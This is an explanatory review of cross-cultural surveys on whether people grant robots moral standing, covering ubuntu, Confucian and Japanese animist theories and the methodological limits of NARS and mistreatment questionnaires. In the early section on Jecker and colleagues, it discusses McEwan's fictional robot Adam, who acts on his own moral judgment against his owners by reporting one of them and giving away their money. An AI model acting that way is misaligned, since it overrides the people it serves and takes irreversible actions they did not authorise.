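# Cross-cultural surveys of whether people attribute moral standing to robots

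## The claimed cultural differences and what a survey would have to show

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. Other people have it, most of us think at least some animals do too, and philosophers disagree about whether a robot ever could. Psychologists and roboticists use questionnaires to study a related question, which is whether people treat robots as having moral standing and whether this varies by country. Much of this research is motivated by the claim that people from relational or animist traditions, in Japan, China, Korea and many African societies, grant robots more moral standing than people from the Christian or secular West do. In a relational tradition, moral standing depends on a being's ties to others and not only on inner capacities such as sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain. Animism is the belief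 or habit of treating objects and natural things as alive or as having a soul.

The public usually hears the claim as a slogan. In *Culture shock in the robot age*, Cross repeats one from the author Thomas Ramge that Europeans see robots as enemies, Americans see them as servants, the Chinese as colleagues and the Japanese as friends. Cross adds that research might not support such strict divisions. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not* states the claim in its title. But seeing robots as friends or enemies is different from attributing moral standing to them, and the scholarly versions of the claim are more specific than the slogans.

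### Three versions of the claim

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) give a detailed African version in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*. They start from ubuntu, often translated as "humanness", and from the saying that a person is a person through other persons. "Person" here means a being with high moral standing. In much African philosophy, humans become persons by degrees as they take part in a community and behave well in it, and some never become persons.

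Jecker and colleagues test this on two robots from novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is the companion of a sick girl. They count her as a person because she is loyal and kind and the girl loves her. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient, rational and better at moral reasoning than the couple who own him. He reports one of them for lying under oath to convict a rapist, and he gives away the money they live on. Jecker and colleagues do not count Adam as a person, because he cannot live in community with the people around him. A Kantian, who looks for rational moral agency, would count Adam as a person, and so would a utilitarian, who looks for the capacity to suffer. Neither would clearly count Klara as one.

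Even in theory, the ubuntu account favours different robots from the ones a Kantian or a utilitarian would favour, so it can't be summarised as giving robots more moral standing. It also puts humans first. If a rescuer can save either a human or a robot but not both, Jecker and colleagues think the rescuer should save the human, other things being equal, even if the robot is an improved Klara who relates to people better than any human can.

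Gordon (2022), in *The African Relational Account of Social Robots*, considered the proposal a step back. He argued that intelligence built into a machine serves all its functions, not just its social ones. He also argued that Adam did the right thing from an impersonal moral standpoint, so a framework that denies him personhood must be badly mistaken. Finally, he called choosing the human over an equally sociable robot speciesism, a preference for one's own species without a moral reason. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, in *Two Steps Forward* (2022), replied that a chess computer may be highly intelligent without being a person, and that intelligence matters morally when it serves social life. They said that Adam intentionally harmed his family and gave them no chance to deliberate with him. They answered the charge of speciesism by arguing that humans' relation to other humans gives them a reason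 to prefer humans, and that an alien would lack that reason.

The answer about Adam will not persuade anyone who thinks that a sentient being keeps its full moral standing however badly it gets on with its family, and that is the point in dispute. But the two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. In their first article, Jecker and colleagues already accepted that Adam was more than an object and that his owner was wrong to smash him with a hammer. Gordon, who criticizes the relational account, is inclined to grant moral and legal personhood to robots like those in the novels, if anyone ever builds them.

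In one Confucian argument, robots have a place in a relational ethic but should not have rights. The argument starts from *li*, or rites, which are patterned acts, as ordinary as a handshake, through which people show that they value each other and what they are doing together. On this view, a person earns respect by taking part in such exchanges and does wrong by failing to do their part. If an engineer testing a humanoid robot kicks it for fun, the engineer fails the obligations of a role in a shared project and damages their own character, but violates no right of the robot's. Kicking it to test its balance may be fine. Philosophers who argue this way want people to give robots role obligations rather than rights, because rights make the parties adversaries. They concede that present robots lack the mental and emotional capacities that rites require, and part of their case for respect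 is that humans degrade themselves when they mistreat machines made in their own image.

The third version, about Japan, is older. Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* (The Japanese and Robots), traces it to a 1973 lecture in Kyoto, in which the anthropologist Tadao Umesao told a conference of industrial designers that the gods had begun to dwell in buildings, machines and tools. Roboticists often cite Kaplan (2004), *Who is Afraid of the Humanoid?* As Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues summarise it in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Kaplan's argument is that Westerners define themselves partly through technology and surround it with taboos, above all one against making artificial humans, while in Japan making and using robots is subject to the same rules as any other conduct. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, describe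 a hypothesis based on religion, that Christianity strictly separates things with souls from things without, whereas Buddhism allows spirits in every object.

Kitano (2006), in *'Rinri'*, gives the fullest version of the animist account. Japanese people once marked tools with the owner's name and the date of first use, when the tool acquired its spirit. Some still take worn-out tools to a temple or shrine for burning. In December 2005 the company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for the robot's safety and the industry's success. But the spirit Kitano describes has little independence. A robot gets its identity from its owner, and only while the owner is using it; the machine most likely to have a spirit is one that has served one household for years. Kitano distinguishes this from Western science fiction, where the robot has a self of its own, and concludes that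 belief in the spirit may make robots easier to accept socially. This claim, like Kaplan's, is about acceptance, and it does not follow that anyone can wrong a robot. Matsuzaki (2010) adds another reason for caution: Buddhist and Shinto thought treats the line between humans and other things as fleeting, yet in Japan too a concealed anthropocentrism, the view that humans are the centre of value, has served to justify human mastery over nature and technology.

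### What a poll can test

The truth of these theories does not depend on public opinion. If nine in ten Ghanaians thought Klara was a mere appliance, Jecker and colleagues could answer that those people were mistaken, just as a utilitarian can hold that most people are wrong about farm animals. A poll finding that most Ghanaians attributed moral standing to Klara would not prove the ubuntu account right either.

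A survey can test the descriptive claim that accompanies the theory. Jecker and colleagues make such a claim when they define "African" and "Western" views as those "widely found among people in those regions", while allowing that not everyone there holds them. Kureha's discussion of the Japanese case shows that such claims can combine three parts: an observation (Japanese people take an animist and friendly attitude to artefacts, and Westerners do not), an explanation (the difference comes from religious tradition), and an evaluation (the Japanese attitude suits a future with robots better). Surveys can test the observation directly, and well-designed ones can also provide evidence about the explanation. The evaluation needs argument as well as data.

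The theories also lack a common prediction. A convinced Confucian will answer no to "Should robots have rights?", and so will someone who thinks robots are mere appliances. The ubuntu account predicts little about attitudes to "robots" in general, because it ties a robot's standing to its relationship with particular people. A fair test of that account would describe the same machine twice, once as new and once after ten years in a family, and see whether the history matters more to respondents in Accra than to those in Berlin.

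Traditions also cross national borders. Jecker and colleagues themselves name a Belgian, Mark Coeckelbergh, and an American, David Gunkel, as leading relational thinkers about robots. Liu and Wang (2026), two philosophers at a Chinese university, criticize existing relational ethics in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity* and propose a different standard.

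### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers who compare countries have measured at least four things, and people who cite them often run these together.

The simplest attitude toward robots is liking or fearing them. The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), a 14-item questionnaire, includes the item "I would feel relaxed talking with robots." Attributing a mind to a robot is a judgment about what the machine is like inside, and a survey question might be "Can this robot feel pain?" Holding a robot responsible concerns moral agency, the ability to act rightly or wrongly. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, compared American and Japanese judgments of robots in dilemmas where saving several people means sacrificing one. A natural question in such a dilemma is "How much blame does the robot deserve for doing nothing?"

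A suitable question about moral standing would be "Would it wrong this robot to smash it, even if its owner agreed and nobody else ever found out?" The wording is clumsy because it has to exclude other reasons for objecting. The owner's agreement removes the issue of property rights, secrecy removes the feelings of onlookers, and asking whether the *robot* is wronged sets aside the Confucian worry about the character of the person smashing it. A respondent who says only that smashing robots is bad may have any of these reasons in mind.

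The four answers can vary independently. Kureha remarks that a man who slaps his television when the picture fails is treating it like a living thing while hitting it, and also cites a Japanese study of children who abused a robot out of curiosity or for fun while regarding it as humanlike. In Japanese folklore, old tools that acquire souls may curse the people around them, so even traditional animism does not guarantee friendliness. People blame companies for oil spills without supposing that a company can be hurt. Confusing the four questions can even reverse a result. In another NARS item, respondents say whether they would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions. Someone might well say yes because a robot with emotions would have moral claims on its owner. That answer would be scored as a negative attitude, even though the person is unusually ready to grant robots standing.

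### What would count as support

To support the cultural claim, a survey must first show that cultures differ on a moral question. Differences in how much people like robots are not enough, and neither are differences in beliefs about robot minds, unless the researchers also show that those beliefs change what people think they owe the robot.

The samples have to be nearly alike in everything but culture, which is hard to achieve. Syrdal and colleagues compared Britain and Japan using questionnaires. In Britain, participants in earlier robot experiments passed them to acquaintances, colleagues and classmates. In Japan, students filled them in after lectures and company employees received them by post. The British respondents averaged 29.5 years of age and the Japanese 24.1. The researchers found no systematic effect of age or student status on the answers. Many comparisons lack such a check,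 but it cannot rule out that people who know volunteers for robot experiments differ in other ways. Some regions are also nearly absent from the research. In 2020, Cross and two colleagues reviewed 50 studies of culture and human-robot interaction. Participants came heavily from Japan and the United States, and Africa was among the least represented regions, so the descriptive side of the ubuntu claim had hardly been tested.

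Next, the questionnaire must measure the same thing in the same way in each country. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and without it they cannot compare average scores. A simple model shows what it involves. Suppose a person's answer to an item is

answer = a + b × attitude + chance,

where *b* is how strongly the item tracks the attitude and *a* is the answer that someone with an attitude of zero would give on average. The same items must belong together in each country, *b* must be the same, and for a comparison of averages *a* must be the same too. Then two people with the same attitude will, on average, give the same answer wherever they live. The condition can fail because people understand the items differently. Syrdal and colleagues raise this worry about the NARS, whose items grew out of what Japanese respondents had said: even a faithful translation may carry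 over ideas that are specific to Japan. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values and gender roles across Europe, reports that tests of invariance usually end with the conclusion that the groups are not validly comparable.

It can also fail because people use the scale differently, whatever the question is about. Some people tick the ends of every scale, others avoid them, and others tend to agree with whatever they read. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) call these habits response styles in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*.

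Suppose researchers ask 100 people in each of two countries whether they agree that hitting a robot wrongs it, on a scale from 1 to 5. In each country, 50 people think it does and 50 do not. In country A, the first group all mark 4 and the second group all mark 2, so the average is 3.0. In country B, 20 of the 50 who disagree mark 4 because they find it rude to contradict a questionnaire. That means 70 people mark 4 and 30 mark 2, so the average is 3.4. The difference would be statistically significant on an ordinary test, and a newspaper could report that people in country B care more about robots, even though opinion in the two countries is the same.

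Researchers measure how big such a gap is with an effect size. The usual one, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. Here the gap is 0.4 and the spread is about 0.96, so *d* is about 0.42. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so politeness alone has produced close to a medium effect. Effect sizes also matter for genuine differences, because with thousands of respondents even a trivial gap passes a significance test.

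Adding an item worded the opposite way partly corrects this error. If the researchers also ask whether people agree that hitting a robot does it *no* wrong, the polite respondents of country B raise that average to 3.4 as well. When the researchers reverse-score the second item and average it with the first, the two errors cancel and both countries score 3.0. A questionnaire whose items all point the same way lacks this correction, and a standard invariance test may miss the problem, since a habit that raises every answer equally looks just like a stronger attitude. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*, a study of how such habits affect invariance tests, notes that many researchers who run these tests overlook the habits.

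Even if a difference survives all this, a survey would still have to show that it comes from the tradition, because the countries with supposedly favourable traditions differ from the others in many other ways. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*, a 2023 review, gives history, religion and exposure as possible reasons why Asians and Westerners react differently, and more than one of these often applies to the same country. China, Japan and South Korea, for example, are the first, second and fourth largest markets for industrial robots. Wealth is also hard to separate from exposure, since richer households and hospitals can buy more machines. Cross finds it difficult to separate culture from Japan's many robots in public places or from government support for the technology. Promotion may matter as well. Sabanovic (2014) points to critical studies of Japanese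 robotics that describe the idea that robots are native to Japanese culture as a product of efforts by government, industry and universities to win acceptance. A Japanese respondent's warmth towards robots could therefore reflect this promotion rather than Shinto.

Comparing two national averages cannot distinguish these explanations, however large the samples. Researchers have to measure the supposed cause in each respondent, along with income and experience of robots. If animism contributes to the difference, more animist respondents within Japan should grant robots more standing than less animist ones, and the gap between Japan and the United States should shrink when researchers compare people with similar beliefs. Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, ran this kind of test on animism and anthropocentrism in those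 two countries.

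## Questionnaires on liking and fearing robots

Most research on culture and robots compares how much people in different countries like or fear robots. These studies do not measure moral standing, but people on both sides of the argument about Japan cite them.

### What the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale asks

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS) in Japan in the early 2000s. Respondents rate 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and researchers add up or average the answers within each of three subscales. Researchers reverse-score the favourably worded statements so that a higher score always means a more negative attitude.

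The first subscale has six statements about dealing with robots. Respondents say whether they would feel nervous operating a robot in front of other people, nervous just standing in front of one, paranoid talking to one, or uneasy in a job using them. They also say whether they would hate the idea of robots or artificial intelligence making judgments, and whether the word "robot" means nothing to them.

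Five more statements concern the influence of robots on society. Four are worries that robots might be bad for children, that they might come to dominate society, and that something bad might happen if people depended on them too much or if robots developed into living beings. The fifth is the statement about feeling uneasy if robots really had emotions. The last subscale, on emotion, has three favourable statements: the respondent would feel relaxed talking with robots, could make friends with them if they had emotions, and feels comforted being with robots that have emotions.

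In all 14 statements, any harm or benefit is to humans. Three describe robots with emotions, but they are about how this would affect the respondent, not whether it would be wrong to hurt such a robot. A low score doesn't necessarily mean warmth toward robots, since a person who thinks of a robot as an appliance has little reason to feel nervous standing in front of it.

The wording also changes between languages. Bartneck posted the Japanese original with five translations in *Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (NARS) Translations*. One person translated each version from Japanese and another translated it back so that the team could compare the result with the original, but some differences remained. The Japanese statement about the word "robot" means roughly that just hearing it makes the respondent want to give up. In English, German, French and Spanish, the statement is that the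 word has no meaning for the respondent. Agreeing with it therefore expresses helplessness in Japanese but very little in English, so the wording alone shows that measurement invariance fails for this item. The English version also asks about feeling paranoid when talking to a computer rather than a robot.

### The surveys behind "the Japanese do not love robots"

In *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) gave the questionnaire to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. Most were university students. The groups differed only on social influence, where the Japanese were more worried, although the researchers had expected them to be particularly positive. The published test result implies a fairly large difference between the Japanese and the Dutch, with an effect size of about 0.7. *Cultural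 differences in attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) added Germans, Mexicans and Americans. The Americans were the least negative and the Mexicans the most, and again the Japanese were not especially positive.

In the most cited version, from 2007, Bartneck and colleagues reported on 467 people from seven countries. They recruited 237 through universities and 230 through online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The university groups are so close in size to those of 2005 (54 Japanese and 28 Dutch) that the three papers probably share many respondents. It is therefore safer to treat them as one study than as three that agree.

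These are the average scores for interaction with robots, with the number of people in brackets:

| Country | University respondents | Aibo communities | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 1.45 (22) | 1.51 (37) | 1.49 |
| UK | 1.75 (29) | 1.59 (29) | 1.67 |
| Japan | 2.04 (54) | 1.57 (81) | 1.75 |
| Netherlands | 2.10 (28) | 1.95 (13) | 2.05 |
| Germany | 2.25 (68) | 1.85 (41) | 2.10 |
| China | 2.22 (20) | 2.13 (24) | 2.17 |
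| Mexico | 4.27 (16) | 1.60 (5) | 3.64 |

The two middle columns above come from a table that splits the averages by group, which is mislabeled in the version of the paper on Bartneck's website. The row labeled as Japan's interaction scores gives 3.23 and 2.07, but Japan's published average is 1.75, which is lower than both. The figures above assume that the rows come in groups of three, one group per country, and that the two column headings are swapped. With this reading, all the group figures average to the published national scores, apart from rounding.

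Bartneck and colleagues concluded that, contrary to popular belief, the Japanese are concerned about the effect of robots on society and particularly the emotional side of dealing with them. The national scores only weakly support this. On interaction, the Japanese did not differ significantly from the Americans (p = .200) and were significantly less negative than the Chinese (p = .006) and the Germans (p = .001). On social influence, the Japanese average of 2.63 was below the middle of the scale and lower than those of four other countries. On emotion, the Japanese had the highest average, 2.84, but only the difference from Germany was significant, and only barely (p = .050).

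Japanese and Americans may still differ, even though the result was not significant. Seven countries make 21 pairs, and with so many tests some are likely to look significant by chance. The researchers therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplies each p-value by 21. Without the correction, the Japanese-American comparison would have had a p-value of about .01, and its effect size is about 0.4.

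The mix of students and Aibo enthusiasts further complicates the comparison between countries. Enthusiasts were less negative on all three subscales, and they made up 60 percent of the Japanese sample but only 38 percent of the German one, which makes Japan look less negative in the pooled averages. Among university respondents alone, Japan is close to the Netherlands and Germany, and the Americans are about 0.6 points less negative than the Japanese, though the paper has no separate test of that gap. The Japanese respondents' greater worry about emotions also disappears in this group, where the Americans scored 3.38 on that subscale and the Japanese 3.09. The survey is therefore good evidence against the idea that Japanese people are unusually fond of robots, but it gives little support to the claim that they are unusually wary of them.

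The Mexican result deserves even less weight than a sample of 21 would suggest. The 16 respondents from universities scored 4.27 on interaction, so they tended to agree that robots would make them nervous. Yet they scored 2.54 on emotion, which, if the researchers followed Nomura's scoring, means they also leaned towards agreeing that robots would comfort and relax them. They may simply have agreed with whatever they read. Or someone may have scored their sheets backwards, since the Japanese instructions list the answers from disagreement to agreement and the Spanish ones list them from agreement to disagreement. Reversing the scores gives 1.73 for interaction and 3.46 for emotion, close to the American students' 1.45 and 3.38. This is a guess, and nothing in the paper confirms it or rules it out.

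### Later comparisons

Vasudevan (2008), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Attitudes Toward Robots*, emailed random samples of academics at Indiana University and Osaka University to avoid a sample of robot fans. The study compared 479 Americans with 237 Japanese. Only 11 of the Japanese were women, so the fairest comparison is between the men. Both groups preferred people to robots, but the Japanese preference was a little weaker (−1.76 against −2.23, on a scale from −3 to 3). The Japanese also felt slightly warmer towards robots (0.94 against 0.42, on a scale from −5 to 5).

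Vasudevan suspected that questionnaires partly measure how people want to appear, and noted that the Japanese see their own culture as friendly to robots. The academics therefore also took implicit association tests, which time participants as they use two keys to sort silhouettes of robots and humans, mixed with pleasant and unpleasant words. In one round robots share a key with the pleasant words, and in another with the unpleasant ones. Someone who associates robots with unpleasant things will be faster in the second round. The score, *D*, is the difference between the two rounds' average response times, divided by the spread of those times.

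On this test, both nationalities associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots, with an average *D* of 0.41 and no significant difference between the countries. In a second test, which used pictures of weapons and harmless objects, the Americans linked robots with weapons more strongly than the Japanese did, although both groups had said on the questionnaire that people are more threatening than robots. Quick associations differ from considered beliefs, and someone who has seen many films about killer robots could make the link without fearing any real machine. Still, the tests suggest that the slightly greater warmth toward robots among the Japanese depends on how researchers measure it.

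*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) combined the NARS with implicit tests in Japan and the Netherlands. In the first experiment, with people aged 30 or under, the Dutch averaged 43.6 and the Japanese 38.0 on a scale from 14 to 70. The difference came mainly from the emotion subscale. The Dutch were about six years younger, and after adjustment for age and education the difference just missed significance (p = .051). In a second experiment, with mostly older people, the two countries differed on the interaction subscale but not on emotion. The printed totals are almost identical (36.3 for Japan, 36.1 for the Netherlands), which does not fit the subscale results, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

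The implicit tests again showed a slight preference for humans over robots and no significant difference between the countries. Dutch participants with more negative NARS scores also had a stronger implicit preference for humans, with correlations between .23 and .31, but Japanese participants showed no such relationship. The questionnaire, the sorting test, or both may have measured something different in Japan. In addition, 210 of the 389 Japanese recruits dropped out or left incomplete data, compared with 60 of the 280 Dutch, and the people who finished may not resemble those who left.

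*Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, used better-matched samples. In early 2014 a survey company recruited 100 people in each country, half in their twenties and half in their fifties, with equal numbers of men and women. All were born in that country and had lived nowhere else. They filled in the NARS, which served mainly as a check on a second questionnaire about humanoid robots. The British had clearly more negative feelings about humanoids than the Japanese, and nationality accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the answers.

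That second questionnaire grew out of Kaplan's idea that Westerners have a taboo against making artificial humans. One of its subscales comes close to testing the taboo directly, with statements such as "The development of humanoid robots is blasphemous." The two countries did not differ on that subscale. The British respondents' greater dislike of humanoids therefore seems to come more from practical worries, such as laziness and lost jobs, than from a religious or philosophical objection.

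The correlations also complicate comparisons of the averages. Among Japanese people in their twenties, those who expected more good from humanoids also had more negative feelings about them (r = .38). Among British people in their fifties, the correlation was negative (r = −.40). Young Japanese people may see both large benefits and large dangers in humanoids, but a habit of agreeing with statements would produce the same correlation.

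Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre high and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Germans averaged 5.74 and the Japanese 5.44. This difference is small (effect size about 0.2, p = .045) and would not remain significant after correction for the 21 measures compared. The differences in unease are more convincing. Japanese respondents reported more fear (2.77 against 2.21) and a stronger sense of emotional threat (3.19 against 2.38), though they also expected to enjoy an encounter with the robot slightly more. Diana and colleagues cite an earlier German-Japanese study that also found less acceptance in Japan, as well as less trust, but similar anxiety in the two countries.

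The largest differences come from a survey that asked where people would want robots. Lee and Šabanović (2014), in *Culturally Variable Preferences for Robot Design and Use*, questioned 73 Koreans, 99 Americans and 46 Turks recruited by word of mouth. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to have a robot help at home averaged 4.01 in Korea, 3.76 in Turkey and 2.78 in the United States. Slightly more than half of the Americans, but only 8 percent of the Koreans, said that robots should have no social role because they are just tools. Still, the Koreans mostly wanted robots as helpers rather than equals. When they could choose several roles, 77 percent picked assistant, 56 percent servant and 25 percent companion.

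Lee and Šabanović also asked about souls, which comes closer to moral standing than anything in the NARS. Turkish respondents agreed most strongly that a tree has a soul (an average of 4.35, against 2.93 in Korea and 2.14 in the United States). But respondents in all three countries disagreed to about the same degree that a robot could have one (averages of 2.03, 2.09 and 1.88). Koreans were enthusiastic about household robots without believing that robots have souls. Religious affiliation was unrelated to the kinds of robot people preferred. People who were more willing to have robots at home tended to agree more that a robot should know how to bow and to whom (a correlation of .42). The researchers treat the bowing statement as a Confucian norm, but it is already about robots in social life, so it may partly measure the same willingness.

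Region is also a poor predictor of attitudes toward robots. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots*, a survey of 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, reports that preferences differed even between countries with similar cultures.

### Why the results conflict

In *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020) reviewed 50 studies and found a mixed pattern. After meeting a robot, Westerners tended to rate it more positively than East Asians did, but there were many exceptions, and Koreans often seemed receptive. Lim and colleagues did not pool the results statistically because the studies' measures and methods varied too much. Sample sizes ranged from 2 to 27,801 people.

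Small samples of students or enthusiasts explain part of the disagreement. With 20 or 30 people per country, a few unusual respondents can noticeably shift a national average, and a real but moderate difference will often not be statistically significant. How respondents are recruited matters just as much. In the 2007 survey, the gap in Japan between university respondents and Aibo enthusiasts was about 0.5 points on interaction, larger than the pooled gap between Japan and Germany.

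People may also have different machines in mind. The NARS does not define "robot", and Diana and colleagues gave it before showing any pictures so that people would answer from their own idea of one. A respondent who thinks of a factory arm and one who thinks of a talking android could give different answers even if they felt the same about both machines. In the 2007 survey, 188 of the 230 Aibo enthusiasts said that robots reminded them of machines, and these people were more negative about social influence and emotion than those who thought of animals. If the usual image of a robot varies by country, some apparent differences in attitude are differences in what people pictured. For the same reason, it is hard to compare responses to the cleaning robot in Germany and Japan with responses to the humanoids in the British-Japanese survey.

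The subscales are not very reliable either. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which runs from about 0 to 1 and rises when people answer related statements consistently. Many want at least 0.70. In the 2007 survey, alpha was 0.79 for interaction, 0.66 for social influence and 0.60 for emotion. As a rough guide, an alpha of 0.60 means that about 40 percent of the variation in scores is noise. Emotion scores were also unstable in an earlier Japanese test of the NARS, with a correlation of only 0.54 when people took it twice. The claim that the Japanese are particularly uneasy about robots' feelings rests on this subscale, which has only three statements, too few to average out much of the noise. Later studies sometimes found higher reliability. Nomura and colleagues, for example, report an alpha of 0.84 for emotion in their British-Japanese sample.

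Researchers most often explain these differences by exposure to robots. Bartneck and colleagues suggest that the Japanese see more robots, in life and in the media, and so know their shortcomings. Diana and colleagues, who found the Japanese *less* negative than the Dutch, suggest that familiarity also makes robots seem normal. Both could be true, but exposure did not predict either result, since it can be used to explain both.

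The evidence on exposure is also inconsistent. Japanese academics in Vasudevan's study reported many more experiences with robots than the Americans did, but in the survey by Zeng and colleagues, the Japanese reported slightly less experience than the Germans. Lim and colleagues describe a French-Japanese study in which longer exposure went with more positive attitudes and accounted for the difference between the countries. Vasudevan, however, found that academics unfamiliar with robots felt warmer towards them. In the 2007 survey, people who had played with an Aibo were less negative about interaction and social influence than other members of the same communities, but owning one made no further difference. People may also seek out robots because they already like them. Bartneck and colleagues suggest giving people the questionnaire before and after they first meet a robot, which would help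 show whether exposure changes attitudes.

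## Surveys that ask about harm, rights and moral standing

Few researchers have asked people in different countries moral questions about robots. In the main survey of this kind, Ikari and colleagues asked 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese people how acceptable it is to mistreat a robot.

### Is it wrong to hurt a robot?

The researchers showed everyone pictures of three humanoid robots and asked them to imagine robots like these. Japanese and Western adults had reacted similarly to the three robots in an earlier study, so using these pictures reduced the risk that the two groups had different robots in mind. Respondents then rated 13 short descriptions from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). Seven described physical mistreatment or neglect, such as firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods, swerving a car to run one over, or leaving one out in the rain. The other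 six described mockery and insults, such as yelling at a robot about the food it had made or telling one that it was too ugly to be at the entrance.

Japanese respondents found these acts less acceptable than Americans did, with an effect size of 0.54. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Japanese respondent would disapprove more than a randomly chosen American about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the countries did not differ. The gap is clear, but the two groups overlap a great deal. Ikari and colleagues published standardised averages, which express each country's score relative to the whole sample. These show the size of the gap but not whether the typical person in either country thought the acts were unacceptable.

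The samples were better than those in most of the attitude surveys. Both covered adults from about 20 to 60, with similar average ages and about equal numbers of men and women. They differed more in education, with 27 percent of the Americans holding a postgraduate or professional degree, compared with 6 percent of the Japanese.

Ikari and colleagues report no test of measurement invariance for the robot items. Cronbach's alpha was very high in both countries (.96 and .95), but this only shows that people answered the 13 items consistently, which could result from a habit of marking high or low numbers. All the items describe mistreatment, so nothing in the scale cancels out such a habit. The two language versions also differ slightly. In Japanese, someone tells a robot that other robots are much more attractive, while in English the person may say it out of the robot's hearing. One or two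 differences like this are unlikely to produce the whole gap.

### Animism, anthropocentrism and the gap

The survey also measured each respondent on the supposed causes. The table shows how much the countries differed on each one and how strongly it was associated with concern for robots within each country, given as a regression coefficient (β). A β of 0.20 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the trait score 0.20 standard deviations higher on concern, with the other variables in the analysis held equal.

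| Trait | Difference between countries (*d*) | β in the USA | β in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animism | none (0.02) | −.07 | .19 |
| Anthropocentrism | USA higher (0.34) | −.22 | −.06 |
| Religious belief | USA higher (1.07) | −.07 | .08 |
| Experience of robots | none (0.01) | −.14 | −.08 |
| Empathic concern | USA higher (0.67) | .32 | .25 |

The figures for religious belief come from a separate analysis that left out animism and anthropocentrism. The paper's main text gives the Japanese coefficient for anthropocentrism as .06 but describes it as negative. The appendix gives −.06, so the main text is missing a minus sign.

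The results only partly support the usual view that animism explains Japanese concern for robots. More animist Japanese respondents did show more concern, but the Japanese were no more animist than the Americans on average, so animism as measured cannot explain why Japan scored higher. A broader measure might still support the explanation. The statements were about everyday habits, such as pitying an old possession when throwing it away or feeling that a handmade object holds part of its maker's soul. Ikari and colleagues left out a further set, on divinity in nature, because it was too close to Shinto belief. That made the questionnaire fairer to Americans, but it also removed the part of animism on which the two countries are most likely to differ.

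In the United States, people who scored higher on animism showed slightly *less* concern. Ikari and colleagues suggest that Americans are used to a sharp line between humans and machines, so a robot that seems too human may repel them. Another possible explanation is that some Americans agreed with most statements regardless of content and also called most acts acceptable, which would make animism appear to go with less concern even if it had no effect. Americans who scored high on animism also tended to score high on anthropocentrism (a correlation of .22), although the two outlooks should conflict, and to report more experience of robots (.46). These correlations were weaker in Japan (.08 and .26).

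Ikari and colleagues' figures suggest that anthropocentrism accounts for at most about 15 percent of the difference between the countries, although they call it the main driver. Americans were about a third of a standard deviation more anthropocentric than Japanese respondents. That would lower Americans' concern by about 0.08 using the American coefficient, or about 0.02 using the weaker Japanese one, out of a total gap of 0.52.

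In the regression that combines both countries, the term for country is almost zero (−.01), probably because the researchers standardised the scores separately for each country first, which would remove the gap before the analysis began. The term is just as small in the version without animism and anthropocentrism, so adding those variables did not shrink it. The published coefficients also imply an average concern of about zero in each country, when the actual averages were −0.27 in the United States and 0.25 in Japan.

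Most of the difference is therefore unexplained. Experience with robots does not explain it, since the two groups reported the same amount and more experienced people showed less concern. Ikari and colleagues point out, however, that Japanese respondents may not have counted characters like Doraemon, the robot cat from a children's comic, as robots. Religious affiliation is not a promising explanation either. About three quarters of the Japanese respondents said they were not religious, and only 2 percent named Shinto as their religion. How often people visited a temple, shrine or church was unrelated to their concern for robots in either country.

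### Disapproval and moral standing

Someone can disapprove of all 13 acts without thinking that a robot has moral standing. They might object because the robot in the woods presumably belongs to somebody, or because leaving a robot in the rain is wasteful. In one item, a person is amused to see someone else dump a robot, and the respondent judges only that amusement, which looks like a question about character. Insulting a machine may strike people as bad manners whether or not the machine can be insulted.

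Matching items with human victims would have helped show whether Japanese respondents are stricter about robots in particular or about the behavior in general. Suppose a Japanese respondent rates shouting at a robot as 5 and shouting at a waiter as 7, and an American gives 3 and 5. The Japanese respondent is stricter about shouting, but both place the robot two points below the human. Ikari and colleagues left out human victims to keep the survey manageable, and adjusted for empathic concern instead. Americans scored higher on empathic concern, so greater self-reported sympathy does not explain the Japanese lead. But sympathy for the unfortunate is different from strictness about rudeness or damage to property. It is also somewhat unclear what the empathy scores measure, because the appendix lists different statements in the two languages. For example, only the English list includes a statement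 about losing control in emergencies.

Even a comparison with human victims needs careful interpretation. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviews 294 academic works on the subject. In one of them, an experiment by Bartneck and Keijsers, participants watched videos of violence against a human or a robot and rated the two about equally unacceptable. The participants are unlikely to have thought robots matter as much as people, and may have been judging the violence rather than its victim. Most of the other experiments on this question in the review found that people give robots less moral consideration than humans.

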